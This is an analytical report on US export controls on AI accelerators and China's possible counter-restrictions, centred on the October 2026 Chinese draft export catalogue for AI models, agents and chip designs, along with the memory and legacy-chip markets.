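# Chinese counter-restrictions on AI chips and technology, and their effect on global compute markets

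## AI chips, US export controls and what a reciprocal restriction would mean

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the accelerators in the world's data centres. Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, makes a competing series called Ascend. Thousands of these chips working together supply compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Companies can either own this compute or rent it.

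Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced accelerators and to the machines that make them. China has responded with counter-restrictions, which are limits on selling or buying chips, materials or AI technology that answer or mirror a foreign restriction. More may follow. When the US government extended its controls in November 2026 to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, China promised "necessary measures", according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). China's options depend on which parts of the chip industry it controls, and for advanced chips it controls rather few.

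### From design software to data centre

An accelerator starts as a design in software. The processor in Nvidia's H200, a chip at the centre of recent disputes, has about 80 billion transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers describe what the chip should do, and electronic design automation programs work out the layout and check it for faults. Three firms dominate the market for these programs: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is based in the US but German-owned.

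The leading chip designers are American as well. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU sales above 90 per cent. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip from which most accelerators descend. Nvidia's lead in raw speed over its American rival AMD has narrowed, and in 16-bit arithmetic AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 12 per cent faster. But the paper attributes much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, the software through which programmers control its chips, because competitors' equivalents are less efficient and fewer outside programs support them.

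Nvidia owns no chip factories and sends its designs to a foundry, which makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The foundry prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, shining light through a patterned mask. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that print with it. American and Japanese firms supply most of the other advanced tools. A printing machine can expose only a limited area at once, which caps the size of a single chip and is one reason Nvidia has built its top accelerators since 2024 from more than one piece of silicon. SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and has had to make its advanced chips with older ones.

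Designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside a fast processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and can move 4.8 terabytes a second in and out of it, according to Nvidia's datasheet (2023). South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron dominate HBM production. When Del Sozzo and colleagues wrote, Chinese memory makers were already producing HBM2, an older generation, and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026.

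The next step, packaging, joins the processor and its memory stacks on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC also does most of this work for Nvidia. It is difficult enough that a shortage of packaging lines has at times limited how many accelerators Nvidia could sell. Ordinary packaging, used for simpler chips, is a separate, lower-margin business, and much of it takes place in China.

Manufacturers then mount the accelerators in servers, often eight to a machine, along with ordinary processors, network equipment and power supplies. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta lead this assembly and have factories in several countries, including China. Finally, the servers go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest fleets, while the big operators in China include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

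China is strong at the two ends of the AI chip supply chain, supplying raw materials at one end and the cheap components and assembly that turn a chip into a working product at the other. The United States and its partners hold the middle, where the steps are hardest to copy. China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which go into chips or into the machines and components around them. Its foundries make large volumes of legacy chips, which come from older manufacturing processes and manage power in servers, cars and washing machines. Its factories also assemble much of the world's electronics.

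### How US rules measure a chip

Export controls on "advanced" chips need a definition of advanced. The main American yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), and the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the official formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable.

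Nvidia lists the H200's peak speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote, this figure applies "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips multiplications by zero in data where at least half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. This shortcut doubles the peak, but the US formula ignores it, so the relevant speed is 1,979 trillion. Nvidia counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so its figure already includes the formula's factor of 2. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The 16-bit figure gives the same result. When a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

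A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, and the H200's is more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. It divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres, and a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category if the result is 5.92 or more.

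TPP doesn't measure memory capacity or speed, which Del Sozzo and colleagues call particularly relevant to AI. A chip with modest arithmetic performance but fast memory can be very good at running a trained model. US regulators have dealt with memory separately.

### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain items for making chips. It applied to chips that reached both a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so the company released nearly identical chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, for China. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, so the controls covered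 those chips too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the bureau also added more types of chipmaking machine. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) followed in 2024.

In April 2025 the US government banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits. It reversed the decision in July and was issuing licences by August, according to the South China Morning Post's *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China*. In December President Trump agreed to sales of the far stronger H200. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip it could export before this decision, and 3.54 times afterwards.

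The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. It moved chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP) and a separate limit on memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments of a chip model to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and a US laboratory must test the chips before they go to China. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States, where it is subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

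These controls covered the physical movement of goods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they depend on stopping restricted companies from getting the same compute through cloud services, but provide no means of doing so. The remote access rule of November 2026 is meant to close that gap by requiring licences for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the history of the controls as an expansion "in fits and starts". The remote access rule also formally abolished most of a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

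### Four meanings of "reciprocal"

A strictly reciprocal restriction would ban the export of China's own finished AI accelerators. This is the weakest threat available to China, because American companies do not depend on those accelerators. China also has few of them to withhold. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that put the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, with a drop to 2.2 per cent expected by 2027. Demand for compute inside China is growing, and the country still imports advanced chips, so it has reason to keep its own at home even without a dispute. A formal ban would therefore change little for the United States. It would mainly affect countries that want Huawei's systems, which are the customers China is trying to win.

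China could instead restrict knowledge, in the form of chip designs and AI models. A draft it published in October 2026 would restrict some of each. Foreigners want some of this knowledge. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly used only a few thousand H800s for its widely noticed models and reorganised the computation to make up for the chips' slow connections. Such techniques are useful to anyone with a limited hardware budget. A restriction could still cover future models, but no government can recall copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, once it has been released.

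The two countries' positions are reversed for materials, because China would be withholding something whose supply it dominates. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of several rare-earth materials. Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, reports that the resulting disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. In late 2025 both governments suspended some of their export controls under a trade truce, which they have extended until 10 January 2027. The licensing requirement helped to bring this about even though it was well short of a ban, and this is the best evidence that China's materials give it real bargaining power.

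The remaining option is to refuse to buy. China had complained for years that it could not get these chips, but after Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing set up its own case-by-case import licences, and the first deliveries under them came only in August 2026 (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). H200 sales to China now need permission from both governments. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without approval to enter the mainland in bulk, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but then stopped shipping them and did not explain why. Refusing to buy reduces the American seller's revenue, but it also deprives Chinese companies of compute they badly want, which makes it hard to sustain.

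Each of the four forms has a section of its own below.

### Degrees of bifurcation

If restrictions on both sides accumulate, the world's AI computing could split between an American-led supply chain and a Chinese one. This split, usually called bifurcation, could be partial or complete.

The mildest form of separation affects only the chips. Chinese companies run their models on Ascend and other domestic accelerators, everyone else uses Nvidia or its American competitors, and the programs and models stay much the same. A deeper separation would also divide the software. Engineers must rework code tuned for CUDA before it runs on an Ascend chip, and Huawei offers its own programming layer in place of CUDA. Once a generation of Chinese engineers has built its tools on that layer, going back to Nvidia would take time and money even if the United States lifted every control.

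Models can also diverge, because developers design them around the hardware they have, as DeepSeek did with the H800. A model that suits the memory and number formats of one family of chips may run poorly on another. In the most extreme case, a bank or ministry in a third country would have to choose one system, with its chips, software, models and technical support, and would find it hard or even illegal to use parts of the other.

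The market in late 2026 is still far from full separation. Nvidia sold chips to China that autumn, and the remote access rule exists because Chinese companies use American chips in data centres abroad. But the pressure is towards separation. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that export controls give the restricted country a powerful incentive to develop alternatives, and they doubt that any performance gap will last. They point to Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution and failed to keep the technology from American and continental rivals. China has much the same incentive as those rivals, but its task is harder, because an emigrating mechanic could carry much of a spinning machine's design in his head, and nobody can do that with an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine and the network of suppliers behind it.

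The chip, software and model layers also need not split at the same time. A European company can run a Chinese open-weight model on Nvidia chips, so the hardware market can split while models are still shared. A Chinese refusal to buy American accelerators would split the chip market and, in time, the software. Limits on exporting Chinese models would restrict a layer that has so far stayed largely open.

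## How China controls technology exports, and the 2026 draft on AI

Chinese law has two systems for controlling technology exports, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs both. The older one is a catalogue of mostly civilian technologies under the Foreign Trade Law. The newer one, under the Export Control Law of 2020, requires licences for dual-use items, which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. China imposed its mineral controls under the dual-use system. The October 2026 draft on AI would instead amend the catalogue, so it would control transfers of know-how, such as models and chip designs, but not finished chips.

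### The technology catalogue and the dual-use list

The technology catalogue dates from 2001. Its first part lists technologies that nobody may export from China, and its much longer second part lists technologies that need an export licence. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English version from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, includes the July 2025 revision, which added several battery-making technologies. CSET takes these additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in those technologies. The same revision removed controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). A country gains little by withholding know-how that foreigners can get elsewhere, so additions to the catalogue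 are a rough guide to where officials think China is ahead.

Under China's export controls, a technology export is a transfer of technology from inside China to outside, through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Examples include selling a patent to a foreign company, licensing a manufacturing process, and sending engineers to install it.

The Export Control Law reaches further, covering physical goods as well as know-how. It also treats supplying a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation as an export, even if the item never crosses the border. The government can apply the law to a single country. *中国出口管制的常态化演进*, by 蒋, 熊 and 时 (2026) of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, notes that MOFCOM tightened controls on dual-use exports to the United States in 2024 and banned such exports to Japanese military users in January 2026. The research firm Trivium China (2026) calls the dual-use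 system "a tool of economic statecraft" and contrasts it with the catalogue, which has attracted far less attention.

The same technology can fall under both systems, so an AI company planning to move work abroad has to check both lists. *AI 企业出海（三）*, another Han Kun paper (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), describes the systems as parallel but not identical. It also finds that since 2025 regulators have looked beyond changes of ownership when they examine transfers of core AI technology.

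### Applying for a licence

A regulation that took effect in December 2024 sets China's procedure for exporting dual-use items. It is available in English as CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). A Chinese company that wants to export an instrument first compares its specifications with the dual-use list to see whether it is controlled. An unlisted item can still need a licence if the company knows, or should know, that it may endanger national security or end up in weapons of mass destruction.

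The company then applies to MOFCOM with the contract, a technical description and a certificate in which the foreign user explains how it will use the instrument. The user also promises not to change that use or pass the instrument on without permission. MOFCOM considers how sensitive the item is, where it is going, who will use it and whether the exporter has a clean record. It has 45 working days to decide, not counting time spent consulting experts or inspecting sites. A single licence covers one export to one user and lasts up to a year, while a general licence allows repeated exports for up to three years. A few low-risk shipments, such as returning goods after repair, need only an online registration.

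Restricted technology in the catalogue goes through a different, two-stage process. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology first review the commercial and technical sides of the exporter's application within 30 working days. If they approve it, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which it needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party and sign a contract. The exporter then submits the signed contract to MOFCOM, which has another 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect on the day MOFCOM issues the licence.

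These time limits add up to nine weeks, not counting negotiation or the preparation of documents. That delay is tolerable for a factory that takes years to plan, but it would be a serious burden on an AI developer that releases a new model every few months. The draft's proposed "automatic" licences for some transfers therefore matter a great deal to the industry.

### Lists that name foreign companies

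MOFCOM also keeps lists of particular customers. Under the Export Control Law, it can put a foreign buyer or user on its control list for breaking an end-use promise, endangering China's national security or using controlled items in terrorism. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* reports that all exports of Chinese dual-use items to the ten entities had to stop immediately, including those already under way. Anyone with a special reason to continue had to apply to MOFCOM.

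The 2024 regulation added a milder watch list for foreign companies whose use of dual-use items MOFCOM cannot verify. On a single day in February 2026, MOFCOM divided 40 Japanese entities between the two lists (Jiang and Xiong, *MOFCOM Announces Tiered Listing of 40 Japanese Entities*, 2026). The carmaker Subaru and the electronics company TDK went on the watch list. Exporters cannot use general licences or online registration for companies on the watch list, so they must apply for each export separately (Digital Policy Alert, *China*, 2026). A company can get off the list by cooperating with MOFCOM's checks.

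In October 2025, China announced new rules on rare earths that would have extended both lists to cover companies at least half owned by a listed company. It suspended the rules a month later under the trade truce, but Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026) stresses that China has not abolished them.

The unreliable entity list has a different legal basis and wider consequences. MOFCOM created it in September 2020 for foreign entities that harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or that cut off or discriminate against Chinese companies in breach of normal market practice. MOFCOM can bar a listed company from trading with China or investing there, refuse entry to its staff and fine it, whether or not dual-use items are involved. It can also give the company a deadline to change course and avoid the penalties. A chip supplier that stops deliveries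 to China to obey American export controls may therefore give MOFCOM grounds to list it.

### How the draft arose

The departure of the company Manus from China helped push the country towards controls on AI. Its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision, attracted wide attention in early 2025. 荣 (2026) recounts the company's move and attempted sale in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews. Manus developed its product in China, but that summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus declared itself independent again.

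The authorities stopped the sale only after the people and the technology had moved. A catalogue entry for agents would have given MOFCOM a say earlier. New rules on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, also address this problem. According to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026), they impose compliance requirements on the export of goods, technologies, services and data.

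A Chinese study reported in June 2026 proposed controls on 63 technologies. The researchers searched patent databases for fields in which China may have an advantage. The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that for advanced materials alone they analysed more than 215,000 international patent records, using machine learning to group them and network analysis to find the key technologies. Experts then helped choose the final 63. Trivium China expected the study to inform export control strategy at the highest level.

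But patents are weak evidence of bargaining power. China holds about 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, yet American companies still have the strongest models. A useful list would also have to identify the technologies that foreigners need and cannot replace, which patent counts do not measure.

By then, officials were discussing AI models directly with the companies. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* traces the closed-door talks back to June, led by MOFCOM and involving the state planning agency. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer also known as Zhipu, about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

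The Financial Times reported the same month that MOFCOM was consulting AI and chip companies, and that officials had asked whether to bar TSMC and the American chip designer Qualcomm from producing advanced chips from Chinese designs (summarised in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, 2026). Such a ban would have been severe because Chinese designers cannot get comparable manufacturing at home.

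During these talks, Washington briefly restricted AI models too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to models, and to access to them, unprecedented. The department soon withdrew the requirement, as recorded in a Shenzhen city government trade bulletin of 6 July, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The episode gave Beijing an American example to cite, although the Chinese draft treats access quite differently.

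### What the draft would ban or restrict

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48 (商务部 [MOFCOM], 2026). It proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Fourteen would go into the prohibited part and 26 into the restricted part. An annex contains the technical thresholds, which 荣 describes in detail. The table combines that account with MOFCOM's published answers and the chip entries in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

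| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models with 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that pass set tests of planning, teamwork or use of tools |
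| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | None | Design technology for advanced AI processors, flash memory and working memory, including 2.5D and 3D AI chips and 3D flash |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's 2021 Data Security Law. Core data concerns national security, the foundations of the economy or other major public interests. Important data is a broader category of data that could do serious harm if leaked or misused. A foreign customer has no practical way to check whether a model was trained on either, so it has to rely on the developer.

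For a model's core technology, meeting any one of the three conditions is enough. The threshold of 10^26 operations, which presumably means the total arithmetic in training, is high. An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a company that gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice would need to run 10,000 H200s for about 290 days to reach the threshold. The unenforced US licensing scheme of January 2025 set the same level for model weights (another name for parameters) and also exempted published weights.

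The parameter threshold is cruder, because two models of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and many of the largest models use only a small share of them for each piece of text. According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the world's top ten. The ranking condition is the least stable of the three, because a model can drop out of the top ten when foreign companies release better ones.

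An AI agent falls under the draft if it passes any one of three tests. The first is breaking a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing up the task and 90 per cent success in the steps. The other two involve at least 60 agents working together, or a choice among at least 200 outside tools. A separate set of conditions, all of which an agent must meet, concerns fast decisions in changing situations and includes beating 90 per cent of people on standard game benchmarks. These conditions could apply to the technology behind the computer opponents that Tencent and NetEase built for video games, though the games themselves would remain free to export.

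The features that can place a chip design under export control include a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or finer, floating-point arithmetic and advanced packaging. Advanced packaging includes 2.5D chips, which place several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base, and 3D chips, which stack them. Both methods combine smaller or older pieces of silicon into a more powerful processor, which is especially valuable to Chinese designers who cannot buy the most advanced manufacturing. 荣 considers the threshold low enough to cover designs from Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, the AI chipmaker Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT.

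The cluster entries cover fast connections between chips, recovery from hardware failures during training, scheduling data traffic and combining different chips in one system. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete plan for a 10,000-accelerator centre to a customer in the Middle East or South-East Asia, or to hand over the source code that manages it. These entries could therefore affect third countries even if China never limits chip exports.

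### Exemptions, registration and final rules

The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. In answers to the press reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), MOFCOM also says the controls do not cover products made with the listed technology. A Huawei accelerator would therefore not be covered, even when its design is restricted.

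Other transfers would get an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says is issued almost immediately after the exporter files. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the main cases, which include releasing AI technology as open source, building and running a Chinese company's own computing centre abroad, having chips made abroad, doing joint research using foreign resources, and working on international standards. MOFCOM promises further help for sharing technology with members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted.

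An advanced open-weight model would pass through the control system once, at its release, and then fall outside it. The automatic licence should not delay the release much, but it would give MOFCOM notice of each important model before foreigners can download it. The ministry could later withdraw the simplified treatment if it wanted more control, and the effect on research would depend on whether it did.

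Registration began on the day of the announcement and continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreign party become its owner or take control of the company that owns it. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The exporter states the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and expected price. Transfers that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed. The provision on foreign control would cover a sale like that of Manus, provided the seller's technology was still in China.

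DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, completed the process within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the news on 22 October. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) presents it as state approval, which is a little strong because Announcement No. 48 requires registration and sets out no licensing decision. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that the registration covers open-source release and foreign licensing of certain recent models and some that MiniMax has yet to release.

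Foreign users could already use both companies' models, so the registrations mainly showed that the procedure worked and that MOFCOM was not holding up prominent developers. In 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI"出海"信心* (2026), the founder of a start-up that sells AI to foreign businesses said that small companies had previously held back abroad because they had to guess where the legal limits lay. The two registrations were an easy test of the procedure because both companies are well known and have a strong interest in open release. An application to license a large unpublished model to a foreign government would be a better test.

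The additions were still a proposal on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), and the comment period ended on 15 November. MOFCOM took more than six months to finalise the draft of its July 2025 catalogue revision and almost a year to finalise the one before. At that pace, the final rules would arrive between spring and autumn 2027, and companies would have to work with registration until then.

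### Three transfers under the draft

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A German software company, for example, might use a large Chinese model to answer customers' letters. Its program sends each letter to the Chinese developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program uses another, and the servers return an answer. The model's parameters stay on those servers, so no restricted technology leaves China, and the company can go on using the model even if it has more than 2 trillion parameters. The same applies to websites, apps and software that customers rent online.

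MOFCOM gave this assurance for restricted-tier models but not for prohibited ones. If the Chinese developer answers German requests from a data centre in Singapore, it must first move the model's parameters there, which counts as deploying the model abroad. MOFCOM would allow an automatic licence if the developer used its own cloud. The customer would probably never notice any of this, but a change in that licensing treatment could still interrupt its service.

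The German company could instead run the model on its own servers to avoid sending customers' letters to anyone else. At one byte per parameter, a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so the company would need at least 15 H200s just to hold it in memory. The legal position depends on whether the developer has published the model's parameters. The company can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open version of Kimi K3 without involving MOFCOM, because their parameters are already public.

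ERNIE 5.0 is different because Baidu has not published it. Once the draft became law, Baidu would need a licence to give the German company a copy; until then, it would have to register instead. The licence would probably be an ordinary one, which has two stages, because a customer's servers are not the developer's own cloud. The duty falls on Baidu in both cases, but the German company would have to wait. MOFCOM's published answers leave open whether the exemption for public technology still applies when a developer adapts a public model for one customer and delivers the altered parameters privately, since the new version has never been public.

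In the third transfer, a Chinese chip designer sends the completed layout of a 3D AI processor to a foreign foundry, which uses the file to make the masks for printing the circuit. The file contains restricted design technology and leaves China, so the transfer needs a licence. But MOFCOM has listed manufacturing abroad as a case for automatic licences, so the designer should be able to send the file almost as soon as it has applied. The designer's obligations under the interim scheme are less clear. An order to a foundry does not transfer ownership of the design, but the foundry has to use the design to make the chips, and the designer must judge whether that amounts to licensing it for use abroad.

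For such a chip, US permission is harder to get than Chinese permission. TSMC reportedly stopped making AI chips at 7 nanometres or finer for Chinese customers in November 2024, and a US rule of January 2025 tightened the checks that foundries must make on orders for advanced chips. Another barrier from China would only hurt its own designers, which is probably why the draft omits the ban that officials reportedly discussed in July. But the automatic licence for manufacturing would not apply if a foreign chip designer such as Qualcomm wanted to acquire the layout and build on it. 荣 reads the chip entries as mainly intended to stop foreigners from acquiring Chinese designs through joint ventures.

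### Whether the draft targets the United States

MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country, region or company. The draft's form supports this, since it applies to every destination, while the dual-use announcements on the United States and Japan named their targets. The draft also covers solar cells and gene therapy, where China wants to protect its own technology regardless of American chip policy.

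Analysts have nonetheless connected the draft with Western policy. In *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, Chan (2026) reports that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft "can be seen as a response" to Western demands for sovereignty over AI, telecommunications and other technologies. Some Chinese commentary also suggests this connection. 荣 describes export control lists as bargaining chips in international talks on AI governance. Cui Fan, a trade professor who defended the draft in Global Times, complained that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology.

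In August 2020, weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, MOFCOM added technology for personalised recommendations to the restricted part of the catalogue. This addition also named no country. TikTok's recommendation algorithm was the most valuable thing a buyer could have acquired, and the change gave Beijing a say in the sale.

The October draft would put much less pressure on American companies. They could still use Chinese models online, download the published ones and buy finished chips. A government trying to hurt American buyers would be unlikely to leave all of these options open. The draft is better suited to preventing another Manus and keeping chip designs under Chinese control, although officials could later use the same licences as leverage. China is responding to Western policy mostly by adopting a similar, though so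 far rather mild, instrument.

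## Withholding finished chips: AI accelerators, legacy chips and memory

The October 2026 draft would leave Chinese companies free to export finished chips. MOFCOM has other powers to stop such exports, and in October 2025 it blocked Nexperia's. Within 24 days, Honda had halted a car plant in Mexico because it lacked parts that sell for pennies. China could not expect a similar effect from withholding its AI accelerators. Its memory makers are growing quickly, but foreign buyers can still do without them.

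### AI accelerators

If China banned exports of AI accelerators, the rest of the world would lose little supply. Chinese makers had only about a twentieth of Nvidia's capacity in 2025, according to an estimate cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, and most of their chips go to Chinese buyers.

Those buyers also go to great trouble to buy or rent American chips. Some do so because they prefer Nvidia's software, but so many probably wouldn't bother if Huawei could fill their orders.

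A Chinese export ban would matter most to buyers who have difficulty getting American chips. Their number may grow because of the US rule of November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that, besides restricting remote access, the rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for users headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company planning its own data centre now has a stronger reason to consider Huawei. If China banned exports, that company would have to apply for American licences again, and China would lose a customer that American policy had pushed towards it.

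A ban would be harder on companies that already run Huawei systems. They would need replacements for chips that fail, and they would have to rework their software to switch to Nvidia. Few companies outside China run Huawei systems so far, and a ban would discourage others from adopting them.

### Memory chips

The two main kinds of computer memory chip are DRAM, which holds data while a program runs, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. China has one large maker of each, CXMT for DRAM and YMTC for NAND. Neither is yet a major supplier of high-bandwidth memory, but servers, phones and laptops all need ordinary DRAM and NAND.

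Demand from AI data centres made both DRAM and NAND scarce in 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* that SK Hynix made an operating margin of almost 80 per cent in the third quarter. CXMT's revenue that quarter was more than seven times its level a year earlier, and its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 to 9 per cent. China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026) gives 10 per cent for the previous quarter, so CXMT has roughly a tenth of the market. YMTC was the third-largest NAND maker by shipments in the second quarter, with 16.5 per cent, ahead of Japan's Kioxia.

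Some foreign companies are interested in this supply. *CXMT's record IPO and Apple talks collide with US curbs* (Li, 2026) describes talks between Apple and CXMT that ran up against American restrictions. But Apple was looking for an additional source during a shortage, which is different from relying on one. CXMT is still trying to establish itself in servers, where a cut-off would affect AI most directly. It planned to send customers samples of new-generation server modules by the end of 2026. Chen cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that server products will bring in nearly 39 per cent of YMTC's revenue by 2028, up from almost none in 2024.

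An export ban on memory would also mainly change which suppliers buyers use, without reducing the world's total supply. DRAM and NAND chips follow common standards, so a phone maker can usually replace one supplier's chips with another's after testing them. If CXMT could sell only in China, Chinese phone and computer makers would buy more from it and less from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which could then sell more to everyone else. Foreign buyers would pay more for some months while they tested parts and rewrote contracts, and the disruption would be worse in a shortage, when nobody has spare stock.

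If China withheld memory chips, it would give up foreign sales at unusually high prices and make its memory companies look less reliable just as they are trying to win larger customers. CXMT is using the boom to pay for its expansion, and it also raised 66.6 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange in July.

China's position may eventually strengthen. Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, notes that limited access to advanced chipmaking tools is an obstacle to that target. A supplier with 30 per cent of the market would be much harder to replace than one with 9 per cent, especially if server makers had come to rely on it. YMTC also has some influence through its patents. According to Korean media reports cited by Chen, Samsung has licensed YMTC's patents on hybrid bonding, a way of joining two finished wafers. The October draft covers design technology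 for 3D flash, so MOFCOM might gain a say over similar future deals.

### Legacy chips and AI servers

Legacy chips, usually defined as those made at about 28 nanometres or larger, accounted for 88 per cent of the chips sold worldwide in 2023 and 40 per cent of their value, according to Legis1, which covers the US Congress.

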